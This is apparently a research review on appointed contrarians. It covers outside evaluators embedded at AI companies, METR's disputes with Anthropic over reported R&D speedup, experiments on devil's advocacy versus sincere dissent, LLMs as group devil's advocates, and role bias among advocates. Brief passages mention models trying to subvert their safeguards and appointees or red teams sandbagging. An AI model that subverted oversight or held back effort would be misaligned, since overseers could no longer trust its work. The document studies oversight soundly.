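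Access to employees matters too. Apollo Research's team will look for signs that models try to subvert their own safeguards or those of their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and OpenAI's researchers may know where to look. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule that Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Under these terms, information like that in the prosecutors' letters in the Adams case could guide Apollo's investigation but might never appear in its report.

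Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The assessors have less access than OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. The limits on them resemble those on an appointed lawyer in the surveillance court.

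Funding is another difficulty. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A large firm can afford to lose a client more easily than a small nonprofit can, but it has a stake in keeping a partnership of this size. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent assessment.

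### METR contradicts its host

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic at least twice in 2026. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed about the level of risk but judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

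The sharper disagreement was over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company wrote in its public risk report in August that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just under two, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and then added that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

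The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close the number was and how unsure the company was about it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. A reader of the public report could not have worked this out, but METR had seen both versions.

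METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day and took up the wider question. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

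METR's main benchmark analysis gave an estimate of 1.9, but other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. Its claim that Anthropic understated the acceleration is better supported than any exact figure, because it rests on comparing two versions of the company's own report.

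Before the November reports appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company to restrain it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it. The November reports are good evidence against complete capture, but they don't resolve the concern about power. An assessor that hopes to be invited back may choose its disagreements carefully, and METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk both times.

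Readers also have to take much of METR's work on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe which ones mattered to its conclusions. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise with four AI companies, the redactions had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. METR got better evidence in the autumn because it had deeper access, but it could publish less of that evidence. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

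## Group experiments: assigned dissent against sincere dissent

The Israeli officer who warned about Hamas held a post that required him to disagree, and his superiors may have discounted his papers for that reason. Nobody knows how they would have treated the same papers from an officer without that duty. Psychologists can study the question in the laboratory by giving similar groups the same objection and changing only the reason someone raises it.

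### The management experiments

Business researchers began with the simpler question of whether planners choose better when somebody attacks the plan. Under the usual method, which they call the expert approach, staff specialists study a problem and recommend a strategy. Devil's advocacy adds a critic who argues against the recommendation. Dialectical inquiry, the subject of a well-known 1969 study by Mason, also has the critic propose a rival plan.

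Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of these techniques in the fifty years after Mason's. The experiments favour devil's advocacy, while the case and field studies support dialectical inquiry. This split is hard to interpret because most participants were students in the experiments and practising managers in the field studies. The managers also had leaders, whereas the experimenters largely left leadership out.

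In a 1990 meta-analysis, the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of many earlier studies. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that he found individuals made better judgements when they had heard a devil's advocate than when they had not. Valacich and Schwenk write in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that both techniques also improve group performance over the expert approach.

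These experiments compare having an objection with having none. People who read a critique as well as the experts' recommendation see two sets of arguments instead of one, so the critique may help simply because it gives them more to think about. The comparison is still useful, because without an appointed contrarian, often no one objects. But to find out whether a sincere objector would help more, an experiment has to include both assigned and sincere objectors.

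### Two objectors with one script

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, had voiced doubts about devil's advocates for years before she tested them. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes her account of two studies she and her colleagues published in 2001.

In the first study, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing among eight bands that ranged from $1 to $75,000 up to more than $525,000. Nemeth knew from earlier trials that people favoured a low figure, and everyone chose less than $150,000.

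Each participant then read messages that seemed to come from the other three but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant. The third, person B, also agreed in some groups but argued for high compensation in others. Where B disagreed, some participants thought this was B's real opinion, and others thought the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments in both versions.

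Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers sorted these by which side they favoured and by whether they were the participant's own ideas or paraphrases of the messages or the case file. People who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most ideas of their own and considered both sides. People who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the position they already held. Psychologists call this bolstering, and it is roughly the opposite of what an organisation wants when it appoints a contrarian.

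The participants did not know what the devil's advocate really thought, so a sceptic could argue that they assumed B secretly agreed with them. If so, an organisation could keep the technique and fix the problem by appointing someone who openly held the opposing view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested that remedy. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the researchers typed the same prewritten objections in every condition with a dissenter. One condition had a sincere dissenter. The other three had a devil's advocate, and differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion:

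- the group did not know it
- the group knew that the advocate really agreed with the majority
- the group knew that the advocate really believed the assigned position

The participants then proposed as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the devil's advocates. Nemeth and her colleagues found no significant difference among the three kinds of advocate.

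The last kind of advocate is the most informative because she differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to object. She believed what she was arguing, everyone knew it, and she used the same words. Nemeth suggests that a person who objects without being asked shows courage and conviction, which makes listeners consider that they may be wrong. She also points out that a group has less reason to engage with a role-player, because nobody can talk one out of the role. Both explanations are plausible, but Nemeth proposed them after seeing the results, and the experiment did not test them separately. The experiment could also easily have missed a modest difference among the three advocates, so finding none is weaker evidence than the advantage it found for sincere dissent.

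William Coleman and Paul Cassell, the lawyers who believed in the positions the Supreme Court appointed them to defend, resemble this last kind of advocate. So does Christopher Hitchens, who appears in Nemeth's own example of a real institution that handled dissent well. After the Catholic Church dropped the adversarial duty of the promoter of the faith, it invited Hitchens to argue against making Mother Teresa a saint. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, though Nemeth suspects that it led to better scrutiny of the evidence. Like Coleman and Cassell, Hitchens believed his case but argued it by invitation. Unlike the advocates in the laboratory, he had already fiercely criticized Mother Teresa in public, so nobody could think he had made up his objections for the occasion.

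Nemeth concludes that the devil's advocate "does not stimulate the kinds of thinking that lead to good decision-making". Her two studies support a narrower claim, because neither tested whether the decisions were good. The first concerned compensation for pain, which has no correct amount, and in the second the researchers rated proposals without finding out whether any would have worked. The bolstering result, as she reports it, also compares assigned dissent only with sincere dissent, so it does not show that an assigned objector is worse than none.

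### Groups that already disagree

Experimenters can also use people's real disagreements instead of scripting dissent. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey recruited 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations and asked each of them privately which option they preferred. They then formed groups of three in which either all the members favoured the same option or one disagreed with the other two. They tested both types of group with and without a devil's advocate, so they could see the effect of each kind of dissent.

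When groups that lean towards an option look for more information, they tend to seek out material that supports it, which makes the option look better than it is. In the experiments, real disagreement prevented this more effectively than a devil's advocate did. Confidence appeared to explain much of the difference, since groups that were less sure of their choice searched less one-sidedly. Three people who agree may stay confident even while one of them plays the critic, because they all know the critic agrees with them.

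This design is less controlled than Nemeth's. A real minority brings its own reasons and may keep defending them after a role-player would have stopped, so its advantage could come from better or more persistent arguments as well as from sincerity. But the participants were working adults with opinions of their own, and they talked to each other instead of reading a script. Sincere dissent did better in both designs, and because the designs have different weaknesses, the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

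Assigned and sincere dissent can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. They asked people individually how they would divide money between two alternatives, then formed groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed. Some groups discussed freely and others had a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and an assigned advocate.

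One possible reason is that the role made the group discuss the disagreement, so the majority could not just outvote it. If so, an organisation would benefit from giving the role to someone in a group that is already divided. Less escalation is not always better, though, because some losing projects recover. Greitemeyer and colleagues discuss whether the escalation was rational.

### Tasks with a right answer

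Assigned advocates look better in experiments where the group has to find a correct answer that no member could find alone. Suppose three people are choosing between two job candidates. All three know the same two good things about Anna. Each also knows one good thing about Ben that the others don't, so Ben has three strengths to Anna's two. Every member starts out preferring Anna, and the group will choose Ben only if they pool what they know. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Groups do badly at it because they spend their time discussing what everybody already knows.

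Groups that pool more of the scattered facts tend to make better decisions. Nicholson cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod of 65 hidden-profile studies. The share of unique information that a group brought out had a correlation of 0.56 with the quality of its decision, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested whether a devil's advocate could help groups solve a murder mystery in which members hold different clues and can identify the culprit by combining them. Roberto (2012) explains in *Devil's Advocates* that the control groups received the standard instructions, while in the other groups the researchers told one member to question assumptions, probe the group's reasoning and encourage people to think differently. Groups with an advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the case freely.

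They also had more personal friction, which Waddell and colleagues thought could make a team less willing to carry out its decision. Kasi's student thesis, *Implications of an Assigned Devil's Advocate Role in a Negotiations Context* (2018), found a similar trade-off among 148 people who worked in groups of four on a sea-survival exercise. Groups with an assigned advocate gave more accurate answers but felt less cohesive, though members' trust in each other did not change significantly.

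These results seem to contradict Nemeth's, but the researchers compared different things and measured different outcomes:

| Source | Comparison | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirituality & Health (Nemeth's first study) | Assigned and sincere dissent, same arguments | Thoughts listed afterwards | More original and balanced thoughts after sincere dissent |
| Nemeth and colleagues | Three kinds of assigned advocate and a sincere dissenter | Number and quality of solutions | Sincere dissent better than all three |
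| *Productive conflict in group decision making* | Assigned advocate and real disagreement | One-sidedness of information search | Real disagreement reduced it more |
| Greitemeyer and colleagues | Both kinds of dissent, alone and together | Persistence with a losing choice | Lower in groups with both |
| Waddell and colleagues | Assigned advocate and free discussion | Quality of the decision | Better with an advocate |
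| Kasi | Assigned advocate and none | Accuracy of the group's answer | Better with an advocate |

Waddell and Kasi had no sincere dissenters, so their results are compatible with the view that a sincere objector is best, an assigned one is second best and having none is worst. The tasks probably matter too. In a murder mystery, an advocate who asks "what else do we know about the gardener?" may prompt someone to mention a clue, and the clue is just as useful whether or not the advocate is sincere. In the injury case, participants had no missing clue to find, so dissent could help only by changing how they thought, and people may be less willing to rethink for someone who is playing a part.

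This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would need a hidden-profile experiment comparing groups with a sincere dissenter, groups with an assigned dissenter and groups with no dissenter, with both kinds of dissenter using the same script.

*How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) reviews evidence that people often stick to a wrong first choice even after hearing everything they need to correct it. They rate information as more relevant and credible when it supports what they already prefer. Klocke lists several interventions that did not improve group decisions, including an advocacy procedure tested by Greitemeyer and others in 2006. Results like this may have led Waddell and colleagues to warn that their own effect could shrink when the hidden profile is stronger.

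Real disagreement has a better record on such tasks. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) studied 135 groups of three whose members agreed or disagreed before they met. According to Klocke's review, disagreement improved the decisions even when nobody started with the right answer. Members of groups that disagreed brought up more information, repeated more of it and weighed it more evenly. A dissenter can therefore be useful even when wrong, as Nemeth also argues.

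### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model can play devil's advocate without facing the social consequences a person might. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) added one to groups making decisions with AI assistance. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), a later paper on design work, describes the groups' task as predicting risk and reports that the model could improve their decisions under the right conditions by leading them to examine the information more carefully.

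Later experimenters have studied groups with a hierarchy. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, put 48 Korean participants into twelve groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus, so the junior seemed to risk losing it by disagreeing with them. Each group discussed two business decisions, such as whom to promote, by text chat for twenty minutes each. The instructions pushed the seniors towards the safe option and the junior towards a bolder one. In one of the two discussions, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the chat and posted a gentle counterargument after about every eight messages.

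With the model present, average satisfaction on a seven-point scale rose from 5.10 to 5.55 for the process and from 5.31 to 5.89 for the outcome. People did not feel significantly safer about speaking up. One junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion", but a senior admitted ignoring the model more as the discussion went on. The options had no right answer, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the decisions improved.

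In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues extended the experiment to 96 people in 24 groups. The juniors' safety scores with the counterargument model match those in the 2025 paper to two decimal places, so the larger study probably includes the earlier participants and should not count as a separate confirmation.

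In half of the groups, the junior could use a new private channel to send an objection to the model, which rephrased it and posted it as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel and could not tell which of the model's messages came from a person. Lee and colleagues expected juniors to feel safer, but their average score for psychological safety was 3.17, compared with 4.25 without a model. Their overall satisfaction with the process was 2.92, compared with 3.79 without a model and 4.92 with one that only made its own counterarguments.

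Interviews suggest why. One junior watched the seniors dismiss the junior's own argument when the AI presented it. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The channel made sincere dissent look assigned, and the seniors gave it less weight, much as Nemeth would have predicted. However, only twelve juniors used the channel, and the seniors may have discounted the dissent more because it seemed to come from a machine than because it looked assigned. Across the experiment, about 80% of the final decisions followed the seniors' preference.

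Two larger studies used tasks with a right answer. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports on 1,475 people in 281 groups who had to choose the best city for a sporting event using facts scattered among the group members. Some groups had a human facilitator, some had GPT-4o as facilitator, some received a single message encouraging them to share information, and some had no help. GPT-4o got people to share more, but neither kind of facilitator significantly changed the decisions. GPT-4o was not acting as a devil's advocate, so the result mainly suggests that sharing more information may not lead to better choices.

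Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Together, the members of each group had ten facts about each candidate, but each member saw only six. In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it judged that a message would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by raising an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It had no access to the facts about the candidates.

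Groups chose correctly more often with the model (52 of 92, or 56.5%) than without it (15 of 46, or 32.6%). The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Most participants received at least one devil's advocate message, but nearly all of them also received summaries, so the experiment does not show how much the objections contributed.

The result is harder to interpret because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may come from persuading a last holdout to join a majority that was already right. These groups also had real disagreement from the start, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the devil's advocate did not have to create it. The same was true in the experiment by Greitemeyer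 and colleagues.

### A judge who only listens

The judge in an AI debate usually takes no part in the discussion, so some of the benefits that groups got from an assigned advocate can't arise there. The advocate in the murder mystery probably helped by drawing out clues that the other members held, but in an AI debate the judge holds few clues, and the debaters decide which of theirs to mention. The personal friction that Waddell and Kasi found also matters less, since the judge doesn't have to work with the debaters afterwards.

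Some direct evidence comes from studies of listening alone. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, a 1984 experiment, had people draw up company strategies after reading or watching experts' advice, sometimes with a critique or a rival plan. Fjermestad's review separates such passive experiments from those in which people argue among themselves, and concludes that the type of participation changes how well the techniques work. Schwenk's finding about individuals who heard a devil's advocate is the best reason here to expect some benefit for a judge. It compares hearing two sides with hearing one, which is also the basic case for debate.

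Nemeth's participants were in some ways more like judges than committee members, because they read prewritten messages on a screen. But they had already taken a position and seemed to have two allies. A judge who has already picked a side might respond to an assigned opponent by bolstering that choice, while a judge who starts without an opinion has nothing to bolster. The human judges in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues stated a view before the debate, and their accuracy still rose, so any bolstering did not cancel the benefit.

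Nemeth also had one role-player face people who seemed sincere. When both sides of a debate are assigned, the judge has equal reason to doubt each debater's conviction, so taking assigned dissent less seriously need not favour either side. An appointed lawyer at the Supreme Court is more like Nemeth's role-player, because the justices know that this lawyer was assigned a position while the opposing lawyer represents a client.

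Klocke's own experiment suggests that a judge could gain even from one-sided speeches. Members of divided groups shared information more selectively than members of united ones, favouring the option they preferred. Yet they evaluated what they heard more fairly, and without any special training they made better decisions. Decision quality was associated with how individual members processed the information, not with how the group discussed it. A judge also weighs information privately, but Klocke's participants had taken part in the argument, which may be why they weighed the information more carefully.

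The research on information search applies to AI debate only if the judge can act on a doubt. When real disagreement made the employees and managers less confident, they could look for more evidence. A judge with a fixed transcript can also become less confident, but can't look for more evidence or question a debater who has skipped over a point, as a committee can. In Nemeth's experiments, the script guaranteed that the assigned objector argued exactly as well as the sincere one, which no court, church or AI developer can count on.

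## Experiments on advocates: what an assigned side does to effort and belief

An appointee who has no script like the one in Nemeth's experiments has to find the objections before making them. Experiments with law students, lawyers and competitive debaters offer some evidence on how hard advocates work for an assigned side, and on whether they come to believe that side is right.

### Searching for facts

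In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a criminal case. Zemp had knocked his friend Adams to the floor of a tavern and thrown something at him, and Adams had stabbed Zemp with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether Adams had used more force than self-defence allowed.

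The students had five chances to buy facts from the experimenter, and each fact cost more points than the last. They believed their pay depended partly on the points they had left, so buying a fact stood in for the time and effort of an investigation. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

Half the students represented one of the two men and expected to earn more if he won. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay did not depend on the verdict. The experimenters also arranged for 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought to favour that student's side.

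When the facts were balanced or favourable, the advocates searched about as much as the neutral investigators. When only a quarter of the facts helped them, the advocates bought 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the neutral investigators. Advocates who thought their opponent was also an advocate bought 27.5 facts when they had the weak side and 17 when they had the strong side.

Lind and colleagues' explanation is that a neutral investigator can stop once the case seems clear, and so can an advocate who already has plenty of good facts, but an advocate with few has to keep looking.

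This is encouraging, because appointed contrarians usually get the weak side. But the advocates' pay depended partly on the verdict, whereas a lawyer appointed by the Supreme Court works unpaid. The experiment therefore doesn't show that duty alone would produce the same effort. It is also little evidence about sandbagging, since no student had a reason to want the assigned side to lose. Finally, Lind and colleagues did not test a case so poor that an advocate might give up, because a side with a quarter of the evidence still has some chance of winning.

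### What reached the judge

The advocates passed on almost nothing that hurt their own side, while the neutral students passed on roughly the mix they had found. Lind and colleagues then paired the students to see what a judge would have received from both attorneys together. The table gives the share of facts that favoured one side. Where only one attorney in the pair was an advocate, that side is the advocate's.

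| Share among the facts found | Two neutral attorneys | One advocate, one neutral | Two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

With two advocates, a case whose facts favored one side three to one looked closer to two to one. The difference in how much each side searched explains most of this. The weak side bought 27.5 facts, and a quarter of them, about seven, were useful. The strong side bought 17, and three quarters of them, about thirteen, were useful. If each side passed on only its useful facts, the weak side would supply seven of the twenty the judge saw, or 35%. If both sides had bought the same number, the weak side's share would have been the original 25%.

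The harder search changed the mix of evidence the judge received without increasing the amount. Each kind of pair presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average, with no reliable difference between the kinds of pair.

Whether this misleads a judge depends on why the early facts were lopsided. Suppose the first witnesses to come forward all happened to be Zemp's friends. Adams's attorney would then help the court by looking further, and two neutral attorneys who stopped early would have passed on the distortion. But if the evidence really does favor one side three to one, the case looks closer to the judge than it is. Lind and colleagues point out both possibilities. They couldn't say which is more common in real cases, because they had fixed the proportions themselves.

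A brief full of facts for a weak side may therefore reflect an extensive search more than a good case. A judge could correct for this if told that one attorney went through 27 facts to find 7 and the other 17 to find 13, but courts seldom see those numbers. The danger is smaller at the Supreme Court, where the record is fixed, and was probably greater for the promoter of the faith, who could call his own witnesses.

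The pairs with only one advocate resemble the Catholic procedure for saints since 1983, in which only the postulator argues a side. In the experiment, this arrangement tilted the evidence towards the advocate's side by 8 to 13 percentage points, whichever side the facts favoured. That gives some support to Gray's criticism of the reform. But the comparison is loose, because the relator is supposed to examine the whole file critically, while the neutral students only added facts of their own.

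The role may also have affected how the advocates read the evidence. Those who faced another advocate passed on slightly more facts that hurt their own side. Lind and colleagues suspect that these students wanted to win so much that they mistook some damaging facts for helpful ones. The students who most overestimated how many facts favoured them also tended to pass on more of the damaging ones, which supports this explanation.

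### What debaters come to believe

Competitive debating is a good place to look for changes in belief because the organisers assign sides at random. Any difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment or from chance. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters at four international tournaments. They learned their topic and side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and then debated for about an hour.

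Just before and just after each debate, Schwardmann and colleagues measured three things:

- factual beliefs, by asking how likely it was that a statement useful to one side was true
- confidence, by asking how likely it was that the side in favour of the motion would win most of the other debates on it
- attitudes, by asking debaters to divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the topic

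For example, one statement for a motion regretting free movement within the European Union was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, did Britain more harm than good. Debaters who answered the first two questions accurately had a better chance of winning a cash prize. The confidence question excluded the debater's own debate, so it measured confidence in the side rather than in their own skill.

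After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for the motion rated the facts that favoured it 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win elsewhere. Schwardmann and colleagues compared the factual answers with those of the adjudicators, who had no side, and found that both sides had moved about equally, so each had shifted by three or four points on average. The two sides' charity choices showed no clear difference before the debate and a small one after it.

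Hearing the other side for an hour did not undo the shift. The gap in factual beliefs was 5.1 points afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues measured confidence again only at the two online tournaments, where the gap went from 6.9 points to 7.9. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance, although a modest narrowing could have gone undetected. At the online tournaments, about 80% of the gap in factual beliefs remained the next day.

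The debaters took in some of the other side's arguments. At the online tournaments, the average number of arguments they could give for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The gap in factual beliefs between debaters whose politics matched the motion and those whose politics didn't also fell, from 4.6 points to 1.4. The debate seems to have narrowed differences that the debaters' role did not require them to defend. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the disagreement between the assigned sides lasted because the debaters had spent the hour reinforcing it.

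Greater rewards for accuracy made no clear difference, even when the prize rose from 5 to 50 euros. This makes it less likely that the debaters were just answering out of loyalty to their assigned side. The adjudicators predicted the size of the shift fairly well.

The debaters' views shifted partly because they searched for arguments one-sidedly. While preparing, they thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. Frenkel and Stark (2016) likewise write in *Improving Lawyers' Judgment* that a partisan role can distort what people believe and what they want to find out.

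### Law students and lawyers

Law students show this effect too, even though legal training emphasises that most questions have two sides. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) tested 391 students at two leading American law schools. They argued a real insider-trading case in groups of three, with one student representing the government, one representing the defendant and one playing a Supreme Court justice. Afterwards, 50% of the government's lawyers predicted a win for the government, compared with 20% of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the justices. Most of the students had received their roles less than an hour earlier.

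That 30-point gap isn't directly comparable to the debaters' shift, which looks much smaller. Spamann asked the students to pick a winner, and a small change of opinion can tip someone from one answer to the other. He notes that the result is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias. In two semesters, he reminded half the students to answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

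An advocate's opinion may shift even before arguing begins. In *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) asked 200 practising lawyers to imagine that they had been hired either by Harrison West, whom a chemical company accused of publishing its trade secrets, or by the company. The lawyers wrote about what they would find fulfilling in the work, but never argued the case. They then judged which of five good and five bad deeds by West reflected his true self.

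On average, West's lawyers thought 3.4 of the good deeds and 2.4 of the bad ones showed what he was really like, compared with 2.5 and 3.2 for the company's lawyers. In a second experiment, another 200 lawyers could enter a $200 lottery by correctly guessing whether West had stolen the secrets. Their opinions of his character still differed by role, but less than in the first experiment.

Members of the public showed a similar pattern when guilt was already settled. Melnikoff and Strohminger told them whether a man on trial for embezzlement had done it, then assigned them to prosecute or defend him. The defenders thought better of his character than the prosecutors did, whether he was guilty or innocent.

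A lawyer can like a client and still judge the evidence fairly, so these ratings are only indirect evidence of how advocates see a case. Writing about the rewards of representing West may also have made his lawyers like him more. An appointed amicus usually has no client to like. The prosecutors' results are more relevant to the promoter of the faith, because they suggest that a duty to argue against someone can lower an advocate's opinion of that person.

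### Conviction and concession

There is only weak evidence that advocates who have persuaded themselves sound more convincing. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters whose earlier beliefs happened to suit their assigned side scored slightly higher with the adjudicators, though the difference may be due to chance. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, studied practice court competitions at four American law schools and found that students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured the side they had been randomly assigned. But the more overconfident students tended to be worse advocates, according to their writing instructors.

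Both findings could be right. Believing a few helpful facts may improve a short speech, while overrating the whole case may leave an advocate unprepared for its weaknesses. The overconfidence may also have come from less able students missing those weaknesses.

None of these researchers counted how often advocates conceded a point. The nearest evidence comes from bargaining experiments that Spamann reviews, in which students played the two parties to a lawsuit. Each side tended to overrate its own case, which led to failed negotiations. When Babcock and others had the students write down the weaknesses of their own case first, both the bias and the failed negotiations disappeared. This may have worked where Spamann's reminder failed because it gave people a specific task instead of a general instruction to be neutral.

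If appointed contrarians behave like these negotiators, they will concede too rarely. A concession would then be more informative than a refusal to concede, because the role discourages conceding. Spada's concession in the cause of Charles Borromeo therefore deserved some weight with the cardinals, provided that he had looked for objections.

Assigned and sincere dissent are not completely separate, because advocates may persuade themselves of some of what they were assigned to argue. The debaters' shift was small, however. A reluctant advocate might go from giving a claim a 30% chance of being true to giving it 34%. Even an advocate who came to fully believe the position might not win over the audience. In Nemeth's second study, the advocate whom everyone knew to believe her assigned position did no better than the other devil's advocates.

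If a colleague studies a plan and sincerely concludes that it will fail, that conclusion is some evidence against the plan. A conviction that comes from being assigned a side isn't evidence, because the same person would probably have leaned the other way if given the other side. Spamann's students made opposite predictions about the same case because they had drawn different roles. A judge should therefore consider an appointed advocate's arguments and ignore how sure the advocate seems.

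The shift in belief is mildly reassuring about sandbagging, since it draws appointees towards the side they are supposed to defend. But the people in these experiments had little to lose by arguing well. A red team that depends on its host for money, or a lawyer who badly wants the other side to win, has a reason to hold back, which may easily outweigh a shift of a few points in belief.

### Years in the role

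Experiments with students and debaters provide good evidence that a role can quickly change someone's beliefs, but they can't show what happens to an official who argues the same side for twenty years.

More time in a role did not clearly strengthen the effect in Spamann's study. One class received its roles five days ahead and showed about the same gap as the classes that received them on the day. That class also had different reading material, and five days is short compared with a career.

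Experience reduced one kind of bias among the debaters. Those with more than the median years of debating had a gap in factual beliefs of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the rest, but they were just as biased in their confidence. Even that reduction may not apply to a defender of the bond, who argues for the marriage every time. Experienced debaters have argued for and against many motions, which could teach them to see both sides.

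Studies of working professionals cover longer periods but usually lack random assignment. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* describes field studies in which forensic experts tended to favour the side that had hired them. Such studies can't show whether being hired caused this, because lawyers may choose experts who already agree with them. The same problem arises with church officials, since a bishop may appoint a defender who already has strict views on marriage, and defenders who dislike the work may leave.

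Long service does not always make an objector rigid. Lambertini, for example, reconsidered the definition of a miracle instead of pressing an objection that would have defeated every claim. A church court could look for a general pattern by randomly assigning new officials to be defenders or assistants to the judges, then asking both groups to assess the same closed cases each year. If the role gradually changes people's beliefs, the two groups' assessments should move further apart over time.

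## Theory: when paid opposition informs a judge and when opponents collude

A decision-maker can do better to pay two partisans than one neutral investigator who looks at both sides, even if the partisans slant what they find and come to believe some of it. The economics paper *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why, based on what people will bother to look for when their pay depends on the decision.

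### Why one investigator stops halfway

Suppose a council has to decide whether to lower, raise or keep the speed limit on a road. There may be a good reason to lower it, such as an accident record that nobody has compiled. There may also be a good reason to raise it, such as long delays for ambulances. If only one reason exists, the council should act on it. If both or neither exist, it should keep the current limit.

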